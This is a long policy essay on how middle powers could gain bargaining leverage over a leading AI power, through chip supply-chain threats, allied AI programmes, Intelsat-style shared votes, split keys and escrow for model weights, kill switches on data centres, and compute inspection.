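A government can also restrict the sale of AI in its own country. This threat is fairly believable, because regulators restrict products all the time and don't need the leader's consent. The European Union has the most to withhold. If it shut out an American developer, the developer would lose a large market, and European companies would lose access to its models while their competitors abroad kept theirs.

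Davidson argues that heavy use of AI gives customers leverage, since a developer loses more by cutting off a bigger customer. But the customer loses more too, so its leverage depends on which side can replace the other faster. A developer that is short of chips can sell the freed capacity to another customer within days, while a bank that has reorganised its work around one model might need a year to switch.

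The threat is also more likely to provoke American retaliation than it used to be. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a presidential executive order against "overseas extortion" of American companies and a US Embassy warning that new British rules would burden them. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Leicht thinks Brussels is also losing its power to make technology companies accept costly rules in return for access to its market.

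### Industry and alliances

Leicht advises weaker parties to control a bottleneck other than AI itself, because as intelligence gets cheaper, progress depends more on whatever remains scarce. Someone still has to manufacture a new vaccine or machine, for example. Japan and South Korea are strong in robotics, Germany and Japan in industrial production, and Israel and Singapore in specialised data.

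These strengths matter to Washington if AI mainly multiplies what a country already has. China does roughly 28% of the world's manufacturing and the United States about 17%. To match China without allies, the United States would need AI that multiplied its output by about 1.65 times as much as Chinese AI multiplied China's. Japan, Germany and South Korea together add about 13%, enough for the American side to match China without any advantage in AI. But the United States would need this help much less if AI soon let it build factories very quickly.

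Military and diplomatic support has a similar value. Japan, South Korea and Britain provide bases, forces and intelligence that the United States would want in a conflict with China. Withdrawing them would weaken the American position in Asia or Europe, but the allies would lose American protection that most of them can't replace. Offering more support may therefore give them more leverage than threatening to withdraw what they already provide.

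### Turning to China

The plan's most drastic threat is to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. This would hurt the United States more than an ordinary embargo, because the lost supplies would go to its rival. Davidson acknowledges that the idea is far outside mainstream politics today, but expects that to change as governments realise what AI means for national security.

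The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could all make this threat, but Taiwan could not make it without arming China, which claims its territory. The others would risk their alliances for Chinese models that are some months behind, and China could also cut them off. Leicht asks why China would keep giving away its best models once other countries depended on them. Leicht thinks America should remain the preferred partner, but accepts that playing both sides may suit some countries.

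### A rival AI programme

A group of countries could also threaten to build frontier AI themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht sketches a joint project by the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Japan and ideally Taiwan. The members would pay an estimated $500 billion upfront, nonrefundable, to a private company run like an American AI lab. Each government would appoint one knowledgeable go-between to keep ministers from interfering.

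The money comes to $125 billion a year over four years, less than a fifth of what five American companies will probably spend on capital projects in 2026. Getting about three million advanced chips would be harder than raising the money. By comparison, Japan's Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips, according to Brookings.

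If the project succeeded, American developers would lose exclusive sales and Washington would lose the power to cut off its allies. Until then, the project would depend on Washington for access to American chips and, at first, to American AI tools for writing software. Leicht would secure that access by threatening the supply of ASML machines and Korean memory, so the project gives allies leverage only if the supply-chain threat works.

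Leicht also hopes that Americans would expect the project to fail and so not bother to stop it early. That expectation might help the project survive, but it would make the project nearly useless for bargaining, because Americans would have little reason to make concessions to prevent something they expect to fail. Leicht would turn to the project only if deals for access failed, although waiting six months might add $100 billion to the cost.

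Brookings proposes a more modest plan in which members would share large training runs, computing capacity and testing, and build their own applications on top. They would focus on hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care who controls the software. This would improve their outside option somewhat without threatening the American lead.

### Whether Washington would believe the threat

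If the Dutch government threatened to halt ASML's exports, Washington would probably expect it to back down, because a halt would damage the Netherlands' most valuable company.

China has shown that a supply threat can work against the United States. In October 2025, it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Within about three weeks, the two governments agreed to a one-year truce in which China suspended the new controls, and the United States reduced a tariff and suspended an extension of its own export restrictions. China had two advantages that no middle power combines: it had already shown its willingness by restricting some rare earths that April, and it did not rely on American troops.

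A middle power might do better with a smaller threat, such as delaying some export licences. The delays would do it little harm, and it could end them as soon as talks progressed. In Leicht's version, the coalition would first offer to keep supplying equipment exclusively to the American side in return for the right to buy a share of the resulting chips. If Washington refused, the coalition would limit supplies, and it would threaten to sell to China only as a last resort.

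ASML and SK Hynix want to sell, so they would lobby against an embargo or try to move production beyond its reach. In the United States, Nvidia would lobby for a settlement, because it needs the parts and wants many customers. Leicht would therefore design threats that hurt Nvidia as well as the American government. Such threats might sway a president who listens to business, but they could also lead Nvidia to look for other suppliers.

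### Holding a coalition together

Some forms of leverage need a coalition more than others. Advanced chips require Dutch machines, so the Netherlands could obstruct their production alone and would want allies mainly to share the retaliation. Data-centre sites are easier to replace, because a leader refused by six countries can build in a seventh that accepts.

Washington can exploit this by offering separate deals. Suppose seven partners demand a concession worth 20 to each, which they will get only if all seven hold out. Washington privately offers each partner 12 to settle alone. A partner that holds out while another settles gets nothing. So each partner should hold out only if it thinks the other six are more than 60% likely to all do the same. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 92% sure of each one. With only three partners, about 77% would be enough.

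A deposit would help if only deserters forfeited it. With a deposit of 6, settling alone would be worth 6 instead of 12, and a member of the group of seven would need to be about 82% sure of each partner's loyalty. Leicht's no-refund rule is less effective against separate deals, because loyal members can't recover their money either. It stops a government from withdrawing its contribution but not from making its own deal with Washington.

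Leicht expects the strongest candidates to be the hardest to recruit. Britain, Japan and South Korea still feel fairly secure in their relations with Washington and have little reason to take a risk on a European project. A realistic first group would be Canada, as much of the EU as possible, and perhaps Australia and New Zealand. That group would include ASML, but not South Korea's memory chip makers or Japan's makers of chipmaking equipment.

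The coalitions that formed in 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid confrontation. Pax Silica, for example, is an American initiative on AI supply chains that had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings. They include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June after France objected. A draft State Department letter says that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

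Middle powers have also begun to work together without the United States. In April, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to cooperate on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, but said this should not weaken the relationship with the United States, Reuters reported. In November, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden agreed to set up an AI defence centre to share good practice and anticipate advances (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026). Canada has become the first non-EU country to join the EU's €150 billion defence purchasing scheme, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. These arrangements may build trust, but they don't commit the countries involved to withholding anything.

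A bargaining coalition could start with three or four countries that control different parts of the chip supply chain, and compensate any member that Washington punished. It could also decide by majority. A 2023 EU law lets the bloc retaliate against economic coercion without unanimous consent. Brookings suggests that members commit to buying from one another, which would give each a reason to stay even if the coalition never made a threat. But Europe's record is not encouraging, because its governments still compete over where to put shared computing centres and which national companies should benefit.

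### How pressing hard can backfire

Brookings expects the United States to put pressure on even a cautious joint effort. Washington could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage countries from taking part. Leicht thinks it might also raise tariffs on unrelated goods or withhold intelligence that Europe needs to help Ukraine. No AI policy can fully protect a country against this. That would take more bargaining power in general, which takes much longer to build than a data centre.

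An embargo can also end the dependence that makes it effective. Liu recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. EUV machines are much harder to copy, but a serious Dutch threat to withhold them would give Washington a reason to spend almost any amount trying.

The leader might also speed up. A leader that expects to lose a supplier in two years has an incentive to stockpile chips and advance its AI as far as it can before then. Davidson admits that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could shorten the time before someone builds it.

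The worst outcome would be a violent crisis, and Taiwan is the most obvious place for one. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a confrontation over the island more likely to end in war. A campaign to redirect or withhold Taiwanese chips would add to the tension, even if its organisers wanted only a say in decisions about AI.

### The threat of preventive attack

A few states could threaten to attack the leader's AI programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat already exists. They expect that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

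They reason that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not its builders could control it. The data centres it needs are hard to hide or defend, and burying them would make them take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that wanted a monopoly should therefore expect interference, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage and possibly rising to open attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which they cite as evidence that governments think this way. They add that the threat of interference gives states leverage to demand openness from rivals, including inspections.

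Burdette and Demelash, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, instead judged war unlikely after comparing three scenarios for preventive military action. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AI that matches humans across most tasks than to stop another state from gaining one. If so, the leader is the state most likely to attack, and an allied frontier programme could become a target.

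The two sides are partly answering different questions. A state could secretly disrupt a rival's project without starting a war, so sabotage could be common even if war is unlikely. They also differ on how suddenly the danger would appear. Mazarr, also of RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven advances, with no obvious moment to strike. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that raced ahead quickly enough might also put itself beyond attack, so the threat could encourage the race it was meant to prevent.

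Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they add that governments have risked nuclear war before, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Whether a country would attack therefore depends largely on what its leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND research poses a dilemma, because officials who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack. Any plan that relies on alerting governments to AI's potential, as Davidson's does, has this problem.

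The RAND researchers seem to have the stronger case on open attack for now. The evidence on covert sabotage is thin, and even successful sabotage might not be reassuring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it. If defences improved until covert methods failed, deterrence would rest on missiles, an arrangement Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

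Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems more resilient to disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Greater resilience would reduce the danger of war, but it could also make the leader less vulnerable to pressure from anyone else.

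Middle powers have little use for this threat. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but neither could credibly threaten America with them over a data centre, and Britain relies on American-made missiles. Davidson wants such countries to keep their ability to retaliate as leverage for the plan's second stage, the demand that superintelligence refuse to crush them.

### Whether middle powers should have more leverage

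The world might not be safer if middle powers got their way. Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased, lists several reasons. A larger number of powerful states may mean more wars. They may also compete harder, for instance by rushing out dangerous technology or handing power to AI systems that don't share human goals. Weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases, are also harder to control when more states can make them.

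Leicht makes a related objection to a cheaper allied programme that would stay about four months behind the Americans and publish its models. Four months after American developers discovered a dangerous ability, every terrorist group would have it too, so the United States would have only that long to prepare its defences.

The main reply is that concentrated power is a single point of failure. If the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, nobody outside could correct it. Davidson thinks many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one. These countries would want American AI companies to keep competing for their business and America to stay democratic, and they might press both superpowers to slow down. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for work on the subject, points to what middle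 powers have already done. The EU passed the first binding rules for frontier developers, Britain founded the first AI safety institute, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together on safety priorities. None of this required threats, so it supports giving middle powers influence more than it supports the harder forms of pressure.

Suppose each powerful government has a 10% chance of going badly wrong. With one dominant government, the chance of disaster is 10%. With three independent governments, the chance that all of them go wrong is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Spreading power is therefore much safer if the others can contain a government that goes wrong, and more dangerous if one such government can ruin everybody.

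The choice of lever affects which of these risks grows. A Dutch right to interrupt chip supplies could restrain the leader without adding another developer to the race. A rival programme would add one, and selling chips to China would strengthen the competitor most likely to catch up.

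## Shared governance and joint custody of weights

If South Korea, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands had enough leverage to win a share of control over American AI, they would need some physical or cryptographic control of the system as well as votes on a governing board. Governments have often shared power through board votes, so votes are the obvious request, but a leader that holds the only copy of the weights can ignore them.

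### What a vote could cover

The partners could ask for a say over training, release, military use or access. A say over training is the most valuable, because it applies before a dangerous model exists and can cover both the model's size and the rules it follows. A say over release would come later, when the developer can already use the model privately, for instance to help build the next one. The partners probably fear military use most, but armed forces keep it secret, so breaches would be hard to spot. Access is the easiest to check, but a partner that can use a model may have no influence over anything else.

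Suppose the United States has 52 votes out of 100 and its partners have 48. If decisions need a simple majority, the partners can only advise. If decisions need two-thirds, partners who together hold 34 votes can block them. The United States can also block them, because the others can't reach two-thirds without it.

A veto lets its holder block a decision but not force one. If each training run needs the board's approval, the partners can stop a run by withholding their votes. If runs go ahead unless the board halts them, the partners need a two-thirds vote to stop one, which they can't get without American support. They should therefore care as much about what happens when the board fails to agree as about how many votes they have.

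### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is one example of such a bargain. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. It chose a joint system mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and because other governments would have to build or permit the ground stations. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

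Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the satellites. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, though other figures in its account imply about 61%. New members could together take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share proportionally. Even then, the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the UK Treaty Series text of the interim agreement of August 1964, lists fourteen matters that required more support, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and charges. A proposal on any of these needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the Americans also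 needed some European votes.

If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for decisions needed to put the first satellites into orbit. The Americans could then go ahead with support from only Canada, Japan and Australia. Europe could therefore only delay the programme, although its veto over charges and several other matters had no time limit. Members took most decisions unanimously, so it is hard to tell how often the possibility of a veto changed what the Americans proposed.

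The Europeans accepted American control of Intelsat at the start in return for a date for renegotiation. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the committee's report. The agreement also settled some principles in advance, such as protecting members' investments and giving every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

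The conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who attended for the White House, recalled for the COMSAT History Project that the head of the American delegation had thought one meeting might be enough, but that reaching an agreement took 27 months. The new terms came into force in February 1973, three years later than planned.

They reduced American power considerably. *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) limits any one member of the board of governors to 40% of the votes. Important decisions need either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they have. On a board of about twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States. The American company that had managed the system also lost that role after a transition period.

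### Whether a renegotiation date helps

The renegotiation date worked for Europe because its bargaining position would improve with time. Forethought explains that everyone in 1964 expected the American technological lead to shrink, so American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. If an AI leader's advantage is growing, a renegotiation date gives the leader a chance to take back its concessions.

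The terms that apply if the talks fail may matter more than the date. The 1964 agreement remained in force until a new one replaced it, and the new one needed approval from members holding at least two-thirds of the voting shares. The United States held more than half, so it could have kept its favourable terms by refusing to sign. It conceded anyway, probably because it still wanted its partners in a single system. An AI leader with a decisive advantage might not care whether its partners stayed.

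Suppose South Korea wins a veto over large American training runs, with a review after five years. If the veto expires at the review unless both sides renew it, South Korea will have to bargain for it again with whatever leverage it has left. If the veto continues until both sides agree on something else, the United States will have to offer something to end it. This second rule protected the United States in the 1960s, and it would protect South Korea if South Korea already had good terms before the review. But the rule works only while the leader still has a reason to respect the agreement.

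A fixed term may still be worth having if the leader would refuse anything permanent. Five years of real control could help a weaker party, especially if rivals might catch up with the leader in that time. The weaker party would want the review to take place well before the lead could become decisive, but it is hard to set a date when nobody knows when that will be. An event, such as a doubling of the leader's compute, could trigger the review instead.

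### Plans for joint AI projects

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies work with companies to train frontier models at highly secure sites. They would begin with a pilot project, increase investment gradually and then bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. A separate agreement would bar states without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing these chips.

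Allies would gain a place inside the leading project, but the United States would have a good deal of power over them because it could threaten their chip supply. To threaten the United States in return, the allies would need to control something inside the project or keep the ability to withhold their part of the supply chain.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives more precise terms, although it says many of the details are probably wrong. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would found it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need the organisation's permission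 to train very large models elsewhere. China could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

The United States would have 52% of the votes. The other eight founders would share 15%, all countries that followed the rules would share 10%, and later investors could buy the rest. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or limiting what values it has would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The table compares this with the two sets of Intelsat rules.

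| | What the US needs to pass an important decision | Can the US block one alone? | Who else can block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat from 1964 | 12.5 points from other members, or 8.5 on some matters after 60 days | Yes | European members together, though on some matters only for 60 days |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Three other governors and two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three | No, it needs three other governors | Any four governors with more than a third of the votes |
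| Intelsat for AGI (proposed) | Five other founders and two-thirds of the votes | Yes | Any four other founders, or members with more than a third of the votes |

The allies' veto depends heavily on the rule on founders' consent. Companies could buy shares but not vote, and if only voting shares counted, the United States might reach two-thirds by itself. If only the nine founders voted, for instance, it would have 52 of 67 votes, or about 78%. Yet the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the founders' consent, so an ally that signed it might have no veto.

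The treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a training run, although development would have to follow a safety policy that a two-thirds majority had approved. Military use isn't on the list either, so the allies would have to argue that it counts as deployment. The treaty also calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States might need its allies much less than it needed Intelsat's members in 1969.

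In the third plan, middle powers own the models themselves. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that these countries pool compute, researchers and data. The founding members would decide whether to license the models to each other, run them centrally or publish them. They could share the rights equally or according to each member's contribution. The blueprint proposes no voting rule, but it recommends managers who can act quickly under the supervision of member states.

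Under this plan, Washington would have no vote and could not switch the models off, but it could still withhold chips. The members would also have to fund the project. Abecassis and colleagues roughly project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, a small fraction of Leicht's estimate for a whole programme. The partnership would improve its members' outside option rather than obtain a concession from the leader.

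Its members would have to trust one another instead. South Korea might worry that France and Germany would one day restrict its access, but all the members would have good reason to keep their promises as long as none could manage without the others. A small country might feel safer with several dependable partners of moderate size than with one very powerful partner.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests leaving development to companies, but with shareholders from many countries and stronger protection against expropriation. It argues that this would be more practical than a joint government project if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would get part of the profits, but their votes would not free the company from American law and could hardly have prevented the June shutdown, for example.

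### Splitting the key

If a developer uses a model after a board votes against using it, the developer's partners may only be able to complain. Forethought is particularly concerned that the United States might seize full control of the project's data centres once it had AGI. The plan would therefore encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and divide them so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them.

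In practice it is easier to encrypt the weights with a key, which is just a large secret number, and split the key. Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands each hold a share, and any three can unlock the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979:

1. Take the key, say 7. Real keys are vastly larger.
2. Choose a random curve that has this height at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + x².
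3. Give each country the height at one other point. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42.
4. When three countries combine their points, only one curve of this kind fits. They can work it out and read off its height at x = 0, which is 7.

Two countries can't recover the key, because for every possible key there is a suitable curve that passes through their two points. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic so that the size of the numbers doesn't give anything away.) The holders can also create a key together without any of them seeing all of it. This matters because if American engineers created the key themselves, they could write it down.

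If any three of five countries can unlock the model, it takes three refusals to keep it locked. The United States could unlock it with two allies, but three allies could also unlock it without the United States. Under Forethought's rule, Washington could veto a release in a vote, but six of its eight allies would still be able to unlock the weights without its help. An American government would probably demand a second lock that only it could open.

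### Access and veto

Escrow can protect access, or it can restrain the leader. If South Korea fears losing access, a third party could hold a copy of the model and release it to Seoul when Washington cuts off the service. If it fears what Washington will do with the model, the holders have to be able to stop the Americans from running it. These purposes require different designs:

| | Escrow that guarantees access | Custody that gives a veto over use |
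|---|---|---|
| What it does | Lets the weaker party run the model after a cut-off | Stops the leader from running the model without consent |
| Can the leader keep its own copy? | Yes | No |
| How many holders should have to agree? | Few, so that a reluctant one can't prevent release | Many, so that the leader can't easily find enough willing ones |
| What else does the weaker party need? | Enough compute to run the model | A way to check that no other copy exists |

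Suppose Washington presses all five holders not to release a model, and each independently has a one in five chance of giving in. The release fails about 6% of the time if any three holders can release the model, and about 67% of the time if all five have to agree. Requiring all five would be much better for a veto over use, since the leader would need to persuade every holder.

Guaranteeing access is the easier of the two because the leader would deposit a copy of its model and keep its own. South Korea could periodically test that the deposited copy works. But a country with too few chips couldn't run the model, so weight escrow needs to be combined with domestic data centres.

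A veto is much harder to enforce because, after three holders have combined their shares, someone could copy the unlocked weights and use them without needing the holders' permission again. To prevent this, the weights would have to stay inside protected chips that unlock them internally and stop working unless the holders keep renewing their permission.

### How the leader could get around it

The leader could keep a second copy. Copying a file of weights doesn't change it, so the partners would have to prove that no copy existed anywhere else. They might manage this for a new model if they supervised its training from the beginning, but it would be practically hopeless for a model that American engineers had already used for months.

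The leader could also train a successor elsewhere, which could make the locked model obsolete without violating the custody arrangement. Preventing this would require both a limit on outside training and a way to detect hidden training runs.

Escrow meant to provide access also becomes less useful as the deposited weights age. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues gave figures ranging from three months to more than six for how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. On those figures, a year-old deposit would probably be worse than a model South Korea could download for free. But they also expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the most dangerous models, in which case even an old deposit might be valuable. A sensible agreement would require the leader to deposit each new model before using it widely, and would allow the partners to respond to a late deposit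 in a specified way, such as by delaying chip shipments.

The leader's main objection is the risk of theft. If each holder keeps a complete copy and has a 5% chance of losing it to spies in a given year, five holders have about a 23% chance of at least one theft. If each instead holds one share of a key that takes three shares to use, the chance that thieves get enough shares is about 0.12%, well below the 5% for a single copy. With nine holders and the same threshold of three, it rises to 0.84%. These figures assume independent thefts, which is optimistic, because an intelligence service that can break into one ministry can probably break into several.

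Splitting a key can make stored weights safer, but it doesn't protect them while the model is running. Whoever controls the data centre may be able to extract them then. If the data centre is in the United States, American forces could also take it over. The partners could then refuse to renew their permission, but this would help only if the chips resisted tampering and stopped running when the permission lapsed.

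Joint custody of a frontier model by several governments remains a proposal, but much of the technology for storing keys is already in ordinary use. Organisations split important keys among several people, and businesses often have an escrow agent hold the source code of software they depend on, in case the supplier fails. Protecting a running model from the country that hosts it is much harder. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible limits built into AI chips, which could help enforce such agreements, may take several years to develop.

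A regularly updated access escrow is therefore the more realistic request for a middle power that wants a concession soon. It would make a cut-off like the one in June much less serious, though it wouldn't restrain the leader.

### Housing the leader's chips abroad

Partners could hold some of the machines that run the weights instead of guarding the weights themselves. Patell and Guest reach this idea by asking when a leader should get its deposit back. If an escrow agent returns the money on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can behave until then and break its promise the next day. One solution is to return the deposit only long after the leader has reached some level of AI, which would at least give other countries time to negotiate or catch up. Another is to choose a deposit, such as these machines, that the leader can keep using while somebody else holds it.

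AI chips would work well as collateral for a promise by the United States. It could put many of them in a country it had little control over and operate them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike gold in a foreign vault, the chips would keep earning money and training models, so the United States might leave them there indefinitely. The host could also count them easily.

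As with a second key, the protection depends on how much compute the leader would have left. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's compute outside the United States. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, losing that half would slow research by only about 29%, although it would leave many customers without service. A leader years ahead might accept those losses. The threat would be more serious if the allies could also stop the leader from replacing the chips, for instance by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory.

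Choosing a host is difficult too. South Korea relies on American troops, so it would hesitate to seize American property. A country independent enough to seize it might also be more willing to steal the weights. Using several allied hosts might be a reasonable compromise, because each would face less of the retaliation and none would control all the foreign chips.

A leader with powerful enough weapons might take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. That would make an attack harder, but a dispute over access would not begin with such a clear signal. If Washington gradually reduced South Korea's access and called the reductions maintenance, the host would have to decide when poor service had become a breach.

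Patell and Guest expect no American government to accept such arrangements today, and they doubt that it clearly should. A smaller version is more plausible. A country that hosts an American company's data centre could ask for the right to take control of it, not just cut its power, if the company broke an access agreement. This would give the host modest security against a breach without asking the United States to surrender much sovereignty.

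### Kill switches on data centres

The plan Davidson published with Forethought would instead leave the data centres in the United States, but with kill switches that allies could use to destroy them if Washington broke a deal to exchange chips for frontier AI. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and mentions the related idea of putting American data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space.

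A threat to use such a switch could be fairly believable after a complete cut-off. South Korea would already have lost the data centres' AI services, so it would lose no further access by destroying them. But it would be destroying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of property in the United States, its main military protector. Washington might call that an act of war, and Seoul would probably expect that response.

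The argument for switches is better between rivals of similar strength. Forethought suggests that the United States and China might each benefit at first from giving the other a way to disable its AI. Either country would then need a much larger lead before it would benefit from breaking an agreement. A middle power has less to offer, because the United States has little to fear from a middle power's AI and would gain little from being able to disable it.

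Accidental shutdowns are a serious problem. Suppose each of nine founding countries can shut down the project alone, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so because of a false alarm or a technical fault. The chance of a mistaken shutdown is then about 9% a year and about 60% over ten years. If two countries have to act together and their errors are independent, the yearly risk falls to about 0.3%. But the more countries have to agree, the easier it is for Washington to block a shutdown by winning a few of them over.

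Even two founders may not make independent mistakes. Allies share intelligence, so one false report could convince several of them that the Americans had broken the agreement. A hacker who broke into the switches could also shut down American AI without persuading any government, so the switches would be an attractive target for China or a criminal group. By then hospitals and power companies in the allied countries might depend on the same data centres.

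The danger would be greatest in a crisis. If Seoul heard that American engineers were about to disable its switch, it would have to use the switch immediately or lose it. Washington might expect this and try to disable the switch without warning. The two governments could destroy the deal this way even if both preferred to keep it. Patell and Guest describe a mechanism that would automatically lock or destroy important American assets after detecting a first strike. This would remove any doubt about whether the allies dared to act, but no person would be involved who might recognise a false alarm.

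A switch that pauses the data centre would be much safer than one that destroys it. Two countries could order a 72-hour stop, for instance, and a larger group would have to approve any extension. Safety systems and hospitals could keep a guaranteed minimum of service. A mistake would be expensive but reversible, and South Korea could use the switch without starting a war. The engineers would have to choose what happens when communications fail. A damaged cable can shut down the data centre if it needs continuous permission from its partners to run. But if it runs until they send an order to stop, Washington can defeat the switch by cutting the cable itself.

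## Inspection rights and what they can establish

A South Korean official who holds a key to an American data centre would still want to know whether the Americans have built another one without a lock. Joint custody has this weakness, and so does any limit on training. Each works only if the weaker party can find out what the leader is doing elsewhere, and inspection rights give it a standing way to try. What inspectors have to show gets harder in roughly this order:

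| What the inspector has to show | Main methods | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large clusters of chips are | Sales records, site visits | Yes |
| What a declared cluster is running | Audited logs, devices on network cables | Logs could start soon, but the devices are prototypes |
| That nobody is hiding a cluster | Comparing chip production with known sites, intelligence work | Yes, but it can never be complete |
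| How a model will behave | Testing it, then checking that the tested version is the one in use | Yes, but tests say little about new situations |

### Finding the chips

Because so few companies make advanced chips, sales records show roughly how many exist and who bought them. Inspectors can then visit the buyers' data centres and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such visits could begin immediately if the host let inspectors in.

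South Korea could estimate how many AI chips use Korean memory without asking anyone for inspection rights. If each chip used eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Korean companies had shipped 40 million stacks, that would be enough for five million chips. But the count wouldn't show where the chips went, or how many others used memory from the American company Micron.

Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the servers time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server receives the reply within a millisecond of sending its message, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from that server. This is cheaper than sending inspectors. However, someone who extracts the key can put it in another machine near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

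Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Public information can't fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 10–20% of the computing power in such clusters in early 2025, and it covered Chinese companies especially poorly.

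### Checking what a declared cluster is running

Inspectors can use a count of chips to estimate the most computation those chips could have done in a given period. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, they complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could have used them for a larger training run in that time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes training limits measured in operations. But inspectors can't tell from the count whether the chips spent those 90 days training a model or serving customers.

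The simplest next step is to record how AI companies use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database that lists every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data. In its example, a company developing AI at full speed uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, and one that has agreed to slow down uses 20%.

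Dean and Larsen think a basic version of these records would be too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they expect auditors to keep the error to about 6%. If that means six points of total compute, a company that reports 20% might be using 26%. Under the square-root rule in Gan's scenario, it would then advance about 14% faster than it admitted, which a partner could probably tolerate. Auditors would also need a rule for research that makes models both safer and more capable, because companies will want to label it as safety work.

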